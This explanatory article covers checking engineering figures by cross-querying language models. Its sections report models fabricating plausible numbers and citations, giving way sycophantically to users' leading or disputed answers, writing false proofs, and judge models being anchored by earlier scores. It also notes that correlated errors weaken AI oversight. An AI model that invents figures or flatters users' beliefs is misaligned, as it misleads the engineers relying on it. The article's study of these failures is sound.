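# Checking Engineering Facts with Several Language Models, and Whether It Reduces Fabricated Numbers

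## What is cross-model checking, and why do engineers use it?

Cross-model checking means using one or more language models to check factual claims generated by a different one. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT, that generates text from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing. An engineer might ask one model for the thermal conductivity of an alloy or the usual service life of a membrane, then ask a second model whether the answer is right. The first model is called the generator, and the second is called the checker.

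Engineers use cross-model checking because language models hallucinate, meaning they present false or unsupported statements as fact. In design work, the troublesome kind is the fabricated number, a specific figure stated as fact that no source, measurement or valid calculation supports. Models learn to produce likely text, and a likely-looking figure can be wrong. A fabricated number comes with a unit and a sensible number of digits, and often a citation, so it looks the same as a figure from a handbook.

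### The carbon cloth at Waterline

Waterline Development, a desalination start-up, was designing a cell that removes salt and other ions from water electrochemically. For the electrodes, it had to choose between carbon cloth, a woven fabric of carbon fibres, and cast carbon. *Water startup forced to build own AI after models cost $200k* (The Daily Perspective, 2026) reports that the team relied on academic papers and used OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to validate its findings. Waterline chose the cloth, partly because it appeared so often in the literature, including a Stanford dissertation on which the team had based its first prototypes. The cloth had conductivity problems, held water in a way that affected ion removal, and degraded faster than cast carbon. Waterline spent four months and $200,000 finding out that the cloth would not work past pilot scale.

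Derek Bednarski, the founder, called the models "confidently wrong in ways that cost us months". The company concluded that models "produce plausible answers that silently break when a problem crosses domain boundaries". This could easily happen with electrodes, because porous carbon is used in capacitors, batteries and desalination cells, and each field has its own published lifetimes. A lifetime measured in a sealed capacitor with a purified electrolyte may be accurate, but it doesn't support a claim about a cell that passes salty water across the carbon for months. A model that combines such figures can build a persuasive case in which every number comes from a real paper that a search will find, even though the number is fabricated as a claim about the desalination cell.

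It is hard to say how much of the loss the models caused. The papers supported the same conclusion as the chatbots, the dissertation had already shaped the prototypes, and a pilot would have cost money with either material. The evidence for the story is thin. The Daily Perspective generated its article with AI and published it under the by-line of an AI persona, and Bednarski now sells a remedy for the problem he describes. Rozum (2026), the company that sells the remedy, complained in its launch announcement of fabricated citations and dropped reasoning steps but did not mention the electrodes or the money. The case is best treated as an example of what can go wrong. It does show that consulting two models is not a safeguard in itself, since Waterline consulted two, and both may well have learned from the same papers.

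### Why ask a second model at all?

People don't look up every figure themselves because it takes too long, whereas a second query takes seconds. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that 61% of researchers use AI to find and summarize the latest research and 51% use it for literature reviews. It also noted that a thorough review in materials science or chemical development can involve thousands of papers. Someone who used a model to avoid reading those papers is unlikely to read them afterwards to check its output.

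Engineers have a further reason to cross-check when they connect models to one another. *Making waves* (2025), a paper in *Water Research*, sets out a framework in which specialized language-model agents would support groundwater monitoring, irrigation scheduling, reservoir management and post-disaster response, and it lists hallucination among the challenges. In such a system, one agent's output can become another's input, so a fabricated flow rate may pass through several agents before a person sees it, and a check between agents may be the only check it gets.

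Waterline responded by building such a check, an internal tool that put questions to several frontier models (the most capable models on the market) and compared their answers. In late January 2026 the founders left the desalination work to develop the tool full time, and in March they launched it as Rozum. According to Rozum, every query runs across the models in parallel. A verification layer then classifies each claim by the strength of the evidence for it, and removes unsupported claims, calculation errors and fabricated citations before the system writes a final answer. The Daily Perspective reported that this can take minutes or even hours, which is too slow for conversation but may be acceptable for the decisions that early customers bring to it, such as a $3 million solar investment.

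### What makes a claim checkable

A claim can be checked only if it is specific enough to be true or false. "Carbon electrodes last a long time" is too vague. If the generator instead writes that carbon electrodes last 10,000 cycles (an invented figure), the claim is more helpful and looks precise, but it still can't be checked. A checkable engineering claim states a value with its unit, the conditions under which the value holds, the material or equipment it describes, and the source it comes from.

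The length of a cycle varies between applications. At ten seconds a cycle, as in a capacitor test, 10,000 cycles take just over a day; at twenty minutes a cycle, as in a desalination cell, they take nearly twenty weeks. The conditions include voltage, temperature, salinity and the definition of end of life, since an electrode that has lost a fifth of its capacity has failed by one convention but not by another. "Carbon" covers both of the materials Waterline was choosing between. Without a source, the checking model can only compare the figure with its own unsourced output.

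A checkable version might be that a named grade of carbon cloth kept 80% of its salt uptake after 10,000 twenty-minute cycles at 1.2 volts in brackish water, according to a specific table in a specific paper. A checker could then dispute any part of it, for example by objecting that the paper tested a different cloth, or tested it in a capacitor, which is the objection Waterline needed.

Two difficulties remain even when the engineer asks for all four parts. First, a long answer may contain a dozen claims, and someone, usually a model, has to separate them. If the condition "in a sealed capacitor" is lost in the process, the checker evaluates a claim that was not in the original answer. Second, a recommendation such as "use carbon cloth" can't be checked as a single claim, because it rests on several numbers and on the reasoning from them to the choice. That reasoning needs its own check,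 since it can be wrong even when all the numbers pass the check.

### Four ways to arrange the models

In the simplest form of cross-model checking, an engineer asks two or more models the same question without showing any of them the others' answers. The engineer then looks up any figure on which the answers differ by more than a set tolerance, such as 5%.

In a review, the checker reads the generator's answer and judges it, preferably claim by claim. This needs only one extra query and works well for long answers, but seeing the generator's figures may bias the checker towards accepting them.

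A vote takes the most common answer among several. The answers can come from different models or from one model asked the same question many times, which is called repeated sampling. Two models seldom give a physical quantity to the same last digit, so someone must decide which figures count as the same before taking the vote.

In multi-agent debate, several models, or copies of one model, answer the question, then read one another's answers and revise their own. They repeat this until their answers agree or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

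These arrangements differ in what they return. Comparison and review produce flags that show the engineer where to look. A vote or a debate produces an answer, and unless the system also reports the split, a figure chosen by three votes to two looks the same as one chosen by five to none. Rozum combines elements of both. Its models answer in parallel, the verification layer reviews their claims, and the user gets a single synthesis.

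Flags are useful only if there are few enough to follow up, and frontier models often disagree. Lenz asked five of them to rate 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. All five returned a usable verdict on 997 claims, and they failed to reach consensus on 63% of those. Their agreement was still well above chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77, and much of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. But an engineer who looked up every claim without consensus would have had to check about 630. Ignoring one-step differences would have reduced that to 23%, or about 230 claims, but would also have missed any error that showed up only as a one-step difference.

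Harder questions make this worse. The Daily Perspective reported that when Rozum's system ran on 1,000 PhD-level benchmark questions, only 5.5% produced clean consensus across all its models. Flagging every disagreement would have meant flagging nearly every question, so an engineer can learn little from the number of disagreements or flags alone.

### How to measure a checker

If a generator produces 100 numbers and 20 are wrong, a checker that catches 60% of the wrong numbers and also flags 10% of the right ones will flag 12 wrong numbers and 8 right ones. It will miss the other 8 wrong numbers.

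| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct numbers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Detection recall is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 12 of 20 flags, also 60%.

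Of the 80 numbers that passed, 8 are still wrong. The check has reduced the error rate in the accepted list from 20% to 10%, which is useful, but a pass doesn't guarantee that a number is correct. If the engineer looks up all 20 flagged numbers in a reliable source, this corrects 12 errors but involves 8 unnecessary searches. Letting the checker replace the flagged numbers with its own is faster but riskier, because it could overwrite the 8 that were right.

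Recall alone is not enough to judge a checker. A checker that flagged all 100 numbers would have a recall of 100% but would be useless. One that flagged 20 at random would catch, on average, 4 of the 20 wrong numbers. Its recall, false-alarm rate and precision would all be 20%, and that precision is no better than the share of wrong numbers in the list. A checker adds information only to the extent that its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate.

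Precision also depends on how good the generator is. If *p* is the share of numbers that are wrong, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If the same checker is used with a better generator, one that gets 50 numbers in 1,000 wrong instead of 200, it catches 30 of the errors and raises 95 false alarms. Precision falls from 60% to 24% even though the checker has not changed. About three flags in four then send the engineer to check a number that was right, and people who get that many false alarms may reasonably stop following them up.

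Checkers sometimes abstain, meaning they give no verdict, and the measured recall depends on whether the people reporting the results count abstentions as flags. If the checker in the example answered "cannot verify" for 4 of the 12 wrong numbers it caught, its recall is 60% when abstentions count as flags and 40% when they don't.

Rozum reported that in an internal test on 484 questions, its verification layer flagged unsupported claims in 76.2% of individual frontier-model responses and caught source errors, such as faulty citations, in 21.3%. The company's announcement refers readers to a technical white paper for the full method but gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many of the flags were justified.

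It also matters that 76.2% is a share of responses, because a response can contain many claims. If a checker wrongly flagged 10% of correct claims, each independently of the rest, a response with fourteen correct claims would have a 0.9^14, or about 23%, chance of receiving no flags. The checker would therefore flag about 77% of such responses, slightly more than Rozum did, even though none contained an error.

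That is probably not what happened. The questions came from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions designed to be at the frontier of human knowledge. Rozum reported an overall accuracy of 65.7% (±4.8 percentage points), 14.6 points higher than the best single model in its system, so that model scored about 51%. Since the best model got about half its final answers wrong and the weaker models got more wrong, a large share of the responses probably contained something unsupported.

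The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the flag counts because exam answers are scored against a key and the flags were not. It is still a limited guide to engineering work, since *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of closed-ended academic questions, multiple-choice or short-answer, whereas Waterline had an open question about a material in a cell of its own design. Rozum also gives its system tools for symbolic mathematics and cheminformatics (software that works with chemical structures), which provide grounded checks, meaning checks against something no language model generated. The company has not published how much of the 14.6-point gain came from these tools and how much from models checking one another.

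## Why do language models invent figures and tell users what they want to hear?

A language model produces a fabricated number by the same process as a correct one, which is why the two look alike. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it towards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly (post-training). After pretraining, the model still lacks reliable facts for many engineering questions. Post-training can then reward it for giving a figure anyway, and for agreeing with the figure the user had in mind.

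### How a model produces a number

A model works with tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a model is given the text "The thermal conductivity of pure copper at room temperature is". Handbooks, lecture notes and supplier pages all give a figure near 400 watts per metre-kelvin (W/m·K), so the model assigns nearly all the probability to tokens that lead to that figure, and in effect recalls a fact.

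Now suppose the question is about a particular sintered copper composite at 350 °C that only one research group has measured, once. From its training, the model still assigns a high probability to a two- or three-digit number followed by W/m·K, and probably to one lower than the figure for pure copper. But the probability is spread over 180, 210, 240 and many other values, and the software picks one. The engineer sees that value but can't see how many others were almost as likely.

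Asking a model the same question more than once can reveal that it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks, producing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. A model that can produce true statements can also be used to judge them, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the judging task, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated and that false statements far outnumber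 true ones. Calibrated means that about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability are true. For birthdays, no pattern separates true statements from false ones. A model that has not seen a person's birthday can only guess whether a given date is correct, so it will usually state the birthday wrongly too.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from a statistical estimate by Alan Turing. A naturalist who has caught many species only once can expect her next catch to include species she has never seen. In the same way, many facts that appear only once in the text are a sign that many others do not appear at all. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier form of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extends it to models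 that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which isn't true of most material properties. Alloys of similar composition have similar conductivities, so a model can land near the right value for an alloy it has never seen. The theorem therefore probably overestimates errors for well-studied families of materials. But an interpolated value is also harder to catch, because it looks reasonable to anyone who knows the neighbouring alloys. The lifetime of an electrode in a new kind of cell fits the theorem's assumption better, since figures from other cells are a poor guide to it. Rarity matters in materials work too. In one test, errors in chemical formulas rose from 0% on well-known compounds to 58% on recent ones.

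Some wrong figures are learned from the training text rather than guessed. If an error appears there often enough, the model will repeat it as reliably as it gives the conductivity of copper. Asking several times won't expose that kind of error, because the answer will be the same each time.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

When no answer is much more probable than the others, a model could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do this because developers tune them to score well on benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing, as a student would on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

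They propose telling the model in the question that it should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that the model's best guess is right, the expected score for guessing is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) The table compares this with ordinary marking.

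| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3 points off for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Any, but the model replies "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under ordinary marking, even the 20% guess scores better on average than "I don't know". With the penalty, only the 90% guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. *Humanity's Last Exam*, on which Rozum measured its 65.7% accuracy, was one of the nine. Accuracy on such a test doesn't distinguish a system that declines the remaining third of the questions from one that makes up answers to them.

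One objection to this argument is that Kalai and colleagues reasoned from incentives and did not test it by training the same model under both marking schemes. Another is that developers also have commercial reasons to avoid false answers, so benchmark scores are only part of what they optimize for.

The proposed penalty also works only if the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. If a model gives 95% confidence to figures that are right 60% of the time, it will still state them under a 75% confidence threshold.

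Training a model to abstain more often can also reduce its correct answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, measured this effect on small open models using trivia questions. Before this training, Google's Gemma-2-9B answered 77.0% of the questions correctly and 22.0% wrongly, and abstained on 0.9%. An existing method, which trains a model to decline the kinds of questions it has previously got wrong, cut wrong answers to 6.9% but also cut correct ones to 64.3%. The researchers' own method trains the model to answer, ask itself a related question, answer the original again and abstain if its two answers conflict. This cut wrong answers to 9.7%, while correct ones fell only to 74.3%. Developers can therefore train a model to guess less, and how many correct answers it loses depends on the method. However, trivia is easier to mark than engineering, and these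 models are far smaller than the leading ones.

Some researchers doubt that any training could eliminate hallucination. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, cites a proof that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly, and concludes that eliminating hallucination is probably infeasible. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a system that has a table of known answers and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a model that can't answer a question correctly hallucinates only if it answers anyway.

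### How often do current models guess wrong?

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a closed-book test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that scores an abstention higher than a wrong answer. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, one of which was science, engineering and mathematics. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention leaves it unchanged.

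The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't answer correctly, and is easy to mistake for the share of all its answers that are wrong.

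Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy on the current version, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. The table shows the rates for both models. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the company's published scores, which are rounded.

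| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not correct (the published "hallucination rate") | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers together | about 24% | about 7% |

The last row is the most useful to an engineer deciding whether to trust a figure from a model. On questions like these, about one in four of the first model's definite answers would be wrong, and about one in fourteen of the second's.

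The ranking of the two models also depends on the marking scheme. Claude Fable 5.1 has the higher accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher net score. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1 would score roughly 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon more than 40. Even the net score is lenient by engineering standards, because with a 1-point penalty a model still gains on average by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

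The confusion over denominators is greatest for models that almost never abstain. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its hallucination rate on the earlier version of the test was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. The 92% rate does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol got 92% of the questions wrong. By the same definition, Gemma-2-9B had a hallucination rate of 96% in the trivia experiment but answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly.

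A low rate can also mislead, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version, 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score. It therefore can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

Models have improved quickly on this test. In the November 2025 paper, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The best is now 54, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. The company has also changed what it rewards, roughly as Kalai and colleagues asked. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test contributes 10% of its overall intelligence index, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. It's not possible to say how much of the improvement came from changes in scoring.

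These rates don't measure how often models get engineering data wrong. Artificial Analysis keeps the questions difficult on purpose, and the headline figures combine engineering with law, health and business. *AA-Omniscience*, its page for the first version, explains that a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources, and another marks the answers. A model that can search the web may also do better than one working from memory.

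### What happens when the user supplies the number?

The question so far has been neutral, but engineers often ask a leading one because they half remember a value and want to confirm it. A leading question can trigger sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with what its user says or seems to want at the expense of accuracy.

The usual explanation is that developers use human approval to train language models in post-training. They show people two answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Someone who doesn't know the conductivity of brass can't judge which answer is accurate, and may prefer the one that is clearer, friendlier or closer to what they already believed. If that happens often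 enough, the language model learns to agree with users. Early evidence for this comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that was keeping sycophancy in check.

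A model is sometimes right to give way to a user, because an engineer who says a value is wrong is often correct. A good experiment therefore has to separate useful corrections from harmful ones. To test whether a model gives way, researchers either state a belief in the question and compare the answer with the answer to a neutral question, or dispute the model's answer after it has given one.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded when their answers to mathematics and medical questions were disputed. The models changed their answers to fit the objection in 58% of cases. They went from wrong to correct in 44% of cases and from correct to wrong in 15%. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer. This is a concern for anyone checking engineering figures, because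 fabricated numbers often come with citations.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered math competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false, then asked models to prove it. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested, still produced a "proof" 29% of the time. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to those on sale in late 2026. The method is still a good way to test a model before relying on it.

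Suppose an engineer designing a cooling plate in cartridge brass asks, "The conductivity is about 400, right?" Pure copper has a conductivity of about 400 W/m·K at room temperature, but cartridge brass has a conductivity of about 120. A sycophantic model might say yes. It might also say that 400 is "a little high" and offer 380, which sounds like an independent correction but is based on the engineer's number. Or it might explain that copper-based materials conduct heat very well and that 400 is typical, which is true of pure copper but not of cartridge brass. If the engineer uses 400, the plate's actual thermal resistance will be 3.3 times the design value.

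Brass is a well-documented alloy, so a current model may well correct the engineer. A model is probably more likely to accept the engineer's figure for the sintered composite, because it has no well-supported figure of its own to compare it with. The question also leaves out the material, the temperature and the unit, so the model can assume values for these that make 400 true.

Asking a second model the same question doesn't solve this. If both agree, the engineer has two confirmations of a number that came from him. It is safer to ask both, "What is the thermal conductivity of cartridge brass at 20 °C, in W/m·K, and what is the source?"

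### What happens when the checker sees an earlier answer?

Another model's answer can lead a checker in the same way. Psychologists call this anchoring when it happens to people. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw it stop at 10 gave an average estimate of 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%.

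*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) listed majority opinions and authoritative references among the influences that can sway a model acting as a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing the judge an earlier score. They had eight models mark 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking guide. The anchored version added a note that the text was a revision, the attempt number and a "prior score" below 4. The researchers drew that score at random, so it contained no information about the text.

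Seven of the eight models gave lower marks in the anchored version. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1. Factual answers and summaries were affected about equally, and code reviews were hardly affected.

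The size of the earlier score mattered less than one might expect. For one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave a mark of 5 a probability of 93% without the note. With the note, nearly all the probability moved to a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like a reaction to being told that the text had failed before than a pull towards a particular number. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, because the two always appeared together. The judges also had no reason to treat the score as random, and a real earlier mark would have deserved some weight.

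Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes about revisions. On the one text they tested, the drop was 0.46 points with this warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason through each criterion before marking increased the drop to 0.63 points. These results show that a warning can't be assumed to work, though one text and one model are not enough to show that warnings never work.

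A second experiment was closer to checking facts, because it used categories with known correct answers. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to classify messages that people had already sorted into three classes for a compliance system. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it was not shown the older model's answer, but only 11.3% when it was. Even without being shown that answer, it repeated the same mistake in 66% of cases, so anchoring was only part of the problem.

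Anchoring also turned some correct judgments into wrong ones. The researchers took 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly and attached a wrong label to each. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without the labels to 68.5% with them. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without the labels, it changed 17 to the wrong class it had been shown.

The warning did help here. Accuracy on those 219 messages was 74.4% with or without the wrong label, although 7 of the 163 correct judgments still changed to match the wrong label. With the warning, GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer of the older model's errors when it could see the wrong answer (22.5%) than when it couldn't (29.7%), but both rates were higher than without the warning.

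The same problem arises when models discuss an answer and change their own to agree with one another. For a single physical quantity, comparing independent answers avoids this, since a checker that was never shown "400" can't be anchored by it. That method doesn't work for a chain of reasoning, because the checker has to read the reasoning to find the mistake.

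## If two models give the same number, how likely is it to be right?

Two models can give the same wrong number even when neither has seen the other's answer. An engineer's trust in a match should depend on how often both models are wrong on the same question, and how often they then give the same wrong value. Two models' errors are correlated when both are wrong on the same questions more often than independent models would be.

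### The chance that an agreed answer is wrong

Suppose two models answer a question separately. Let *r* be the chance that both are right, *c* the chance that both are wrong, and *s* the chance that they give the same wrong value when both are wrong. They can agree by both being right, which has a chance of *r*, or by giving the same wrong value, which has a chance of *c* × *s*. So

chance that an agreed answer is wrong = *cs* / (*r* + *cs*).

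If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If two wrong answers match 10% of the time (*s* = 0.1), the models give the same wrong value on 0.4% of questions. They agree on 64.4% of questions in total, so about 0.6% of their agreed answers are wrong (0.4 / 64.4).

If the models' errors overlap so that both are wrong on 12% of questions, each is wrong alone on another 8%, and both are right on the remaining 72%. With *s* at 0.6, their agreed answers are wrong 9.1% of the time. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any particular pair of models. The table gives the resulting counts for 1,000 questions.

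| | Independent errors, *s* = 0.1 | Correlated errors, *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Same wrong value | 4 | 72 |
| Different answers | 356 | 208 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 9.1% |

Comparing models catches far fewer errors when their errors are correlated. If one of the models is the generator, it makes 200 errors in either case. Disagreement exposes 196 of them when errors are independent but only 128 when they are correlated, so detection recall falls from 98% to 64%. An engineer who looks up every disagreement has less work in the correlated case and could easily take the higher agreement as a good sign. Precision also rises, from 55% to 62%, so checking the flagged answers would not reveal the problem.

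Raising only *c* to 0.12 would make 1.6% of agreed answers wrong, and raising only *s* to 0.6 would make 3.6% wrong. The difficulty of the questions matters more than either. If each model were wrong half the time, with *s* still at 0.6 and the same correlation between their errors, 37.5% of agreed answers would be wrong. Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence on hard questions, where engineers have the most reason to want a second opinion.

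### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured *s* on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%. Most of those questions had nine wrong options, and chance would give about 13%.

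These models are now old, but newer ones also share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding asked each question several times and used each model's most common answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong (71%), and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%). Ding estimated that 27% to 38% would match by chance, after allowing for each model's preference for certain letters. The Opus result was not statistically significant.

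Ding's figures allow a rough check of the formula's result. GPT-4.1 agreed with the Claude models on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). Between a fifth and just under half of the agreed answers were therefore wrong, far above the 9.1% in the example, mainly because these models got so many of the questions wrong. Ding calls this comparison exploratory, and 12 to 15 shared errors are too few to give a precise rate.

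Some of the shared errors may come from the test rather than the models. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions look ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. This inflates *s* most for the best models, because they make fewer real mistakes.

Raw agreement is a poor way to compare pairs of models, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

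CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the measured pair would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. A score of 0 means the pair agrees no more often than that, and 1 means they always agree. On four-option questions, the correlated pair in the example would score about 0.40. The measure can also use the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice.

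Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty probably isn't the main reason. More accurate models may fail only on hard questions, which may have especially tempting wrong answers, but the study found that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

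A September 2026 study covers more recent models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks, with five answers from each model to every question. Among cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, they calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. In the notation above, this share is *cs* / (1 − *r*), so it is lower than *s*. It would be 1% for the independent pair in the example and 26% for the correlated pair.

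Four pairs chosen to illustrate the spread on GPQA Diamond had rates from 2.1% to 46.5%. A low rate doesn't prove that the models' errors are independent. If one model is much better than the other, only the weaker model is wrong in most of the cases, which lowers the rate.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reported an even higher overlap. The 15 models answered 305 four-option questions on Colombian law without internet access. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be directly comparable with *s*. If three models fail and two of them choose the same option, two-thirds of the failing models share the most common error, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair. Two depended on a document the models did not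 have, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote often failed to select it. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and the average accuracy of about 75%, so it helps a user who doesn't know in advance which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. But if 15 models with an average accuracy of about 75% had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

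High agreement can also hide errors in tasks that require interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties that school students had in mathematics tutoring sessions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, the same as among the five models in Lenz's fact-checking test. Yet their consensus matched the human reference labels no better than the best single model did. Those labels may be uncertain, because the two human raters agreed with each other less than the models did before settling on them. Even so, the models tended to differ from the labels in the same direction.

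### Does it help to choose models from different developers?

Kim and colleagues tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes, as an engineer who checks ChatGPT with Claude or Gemini probably assumes. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. The table gives the effect of each factor on *s*, in percentage points. The last row combines three of their published coefficients.

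| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both models from the same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Both built on the same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

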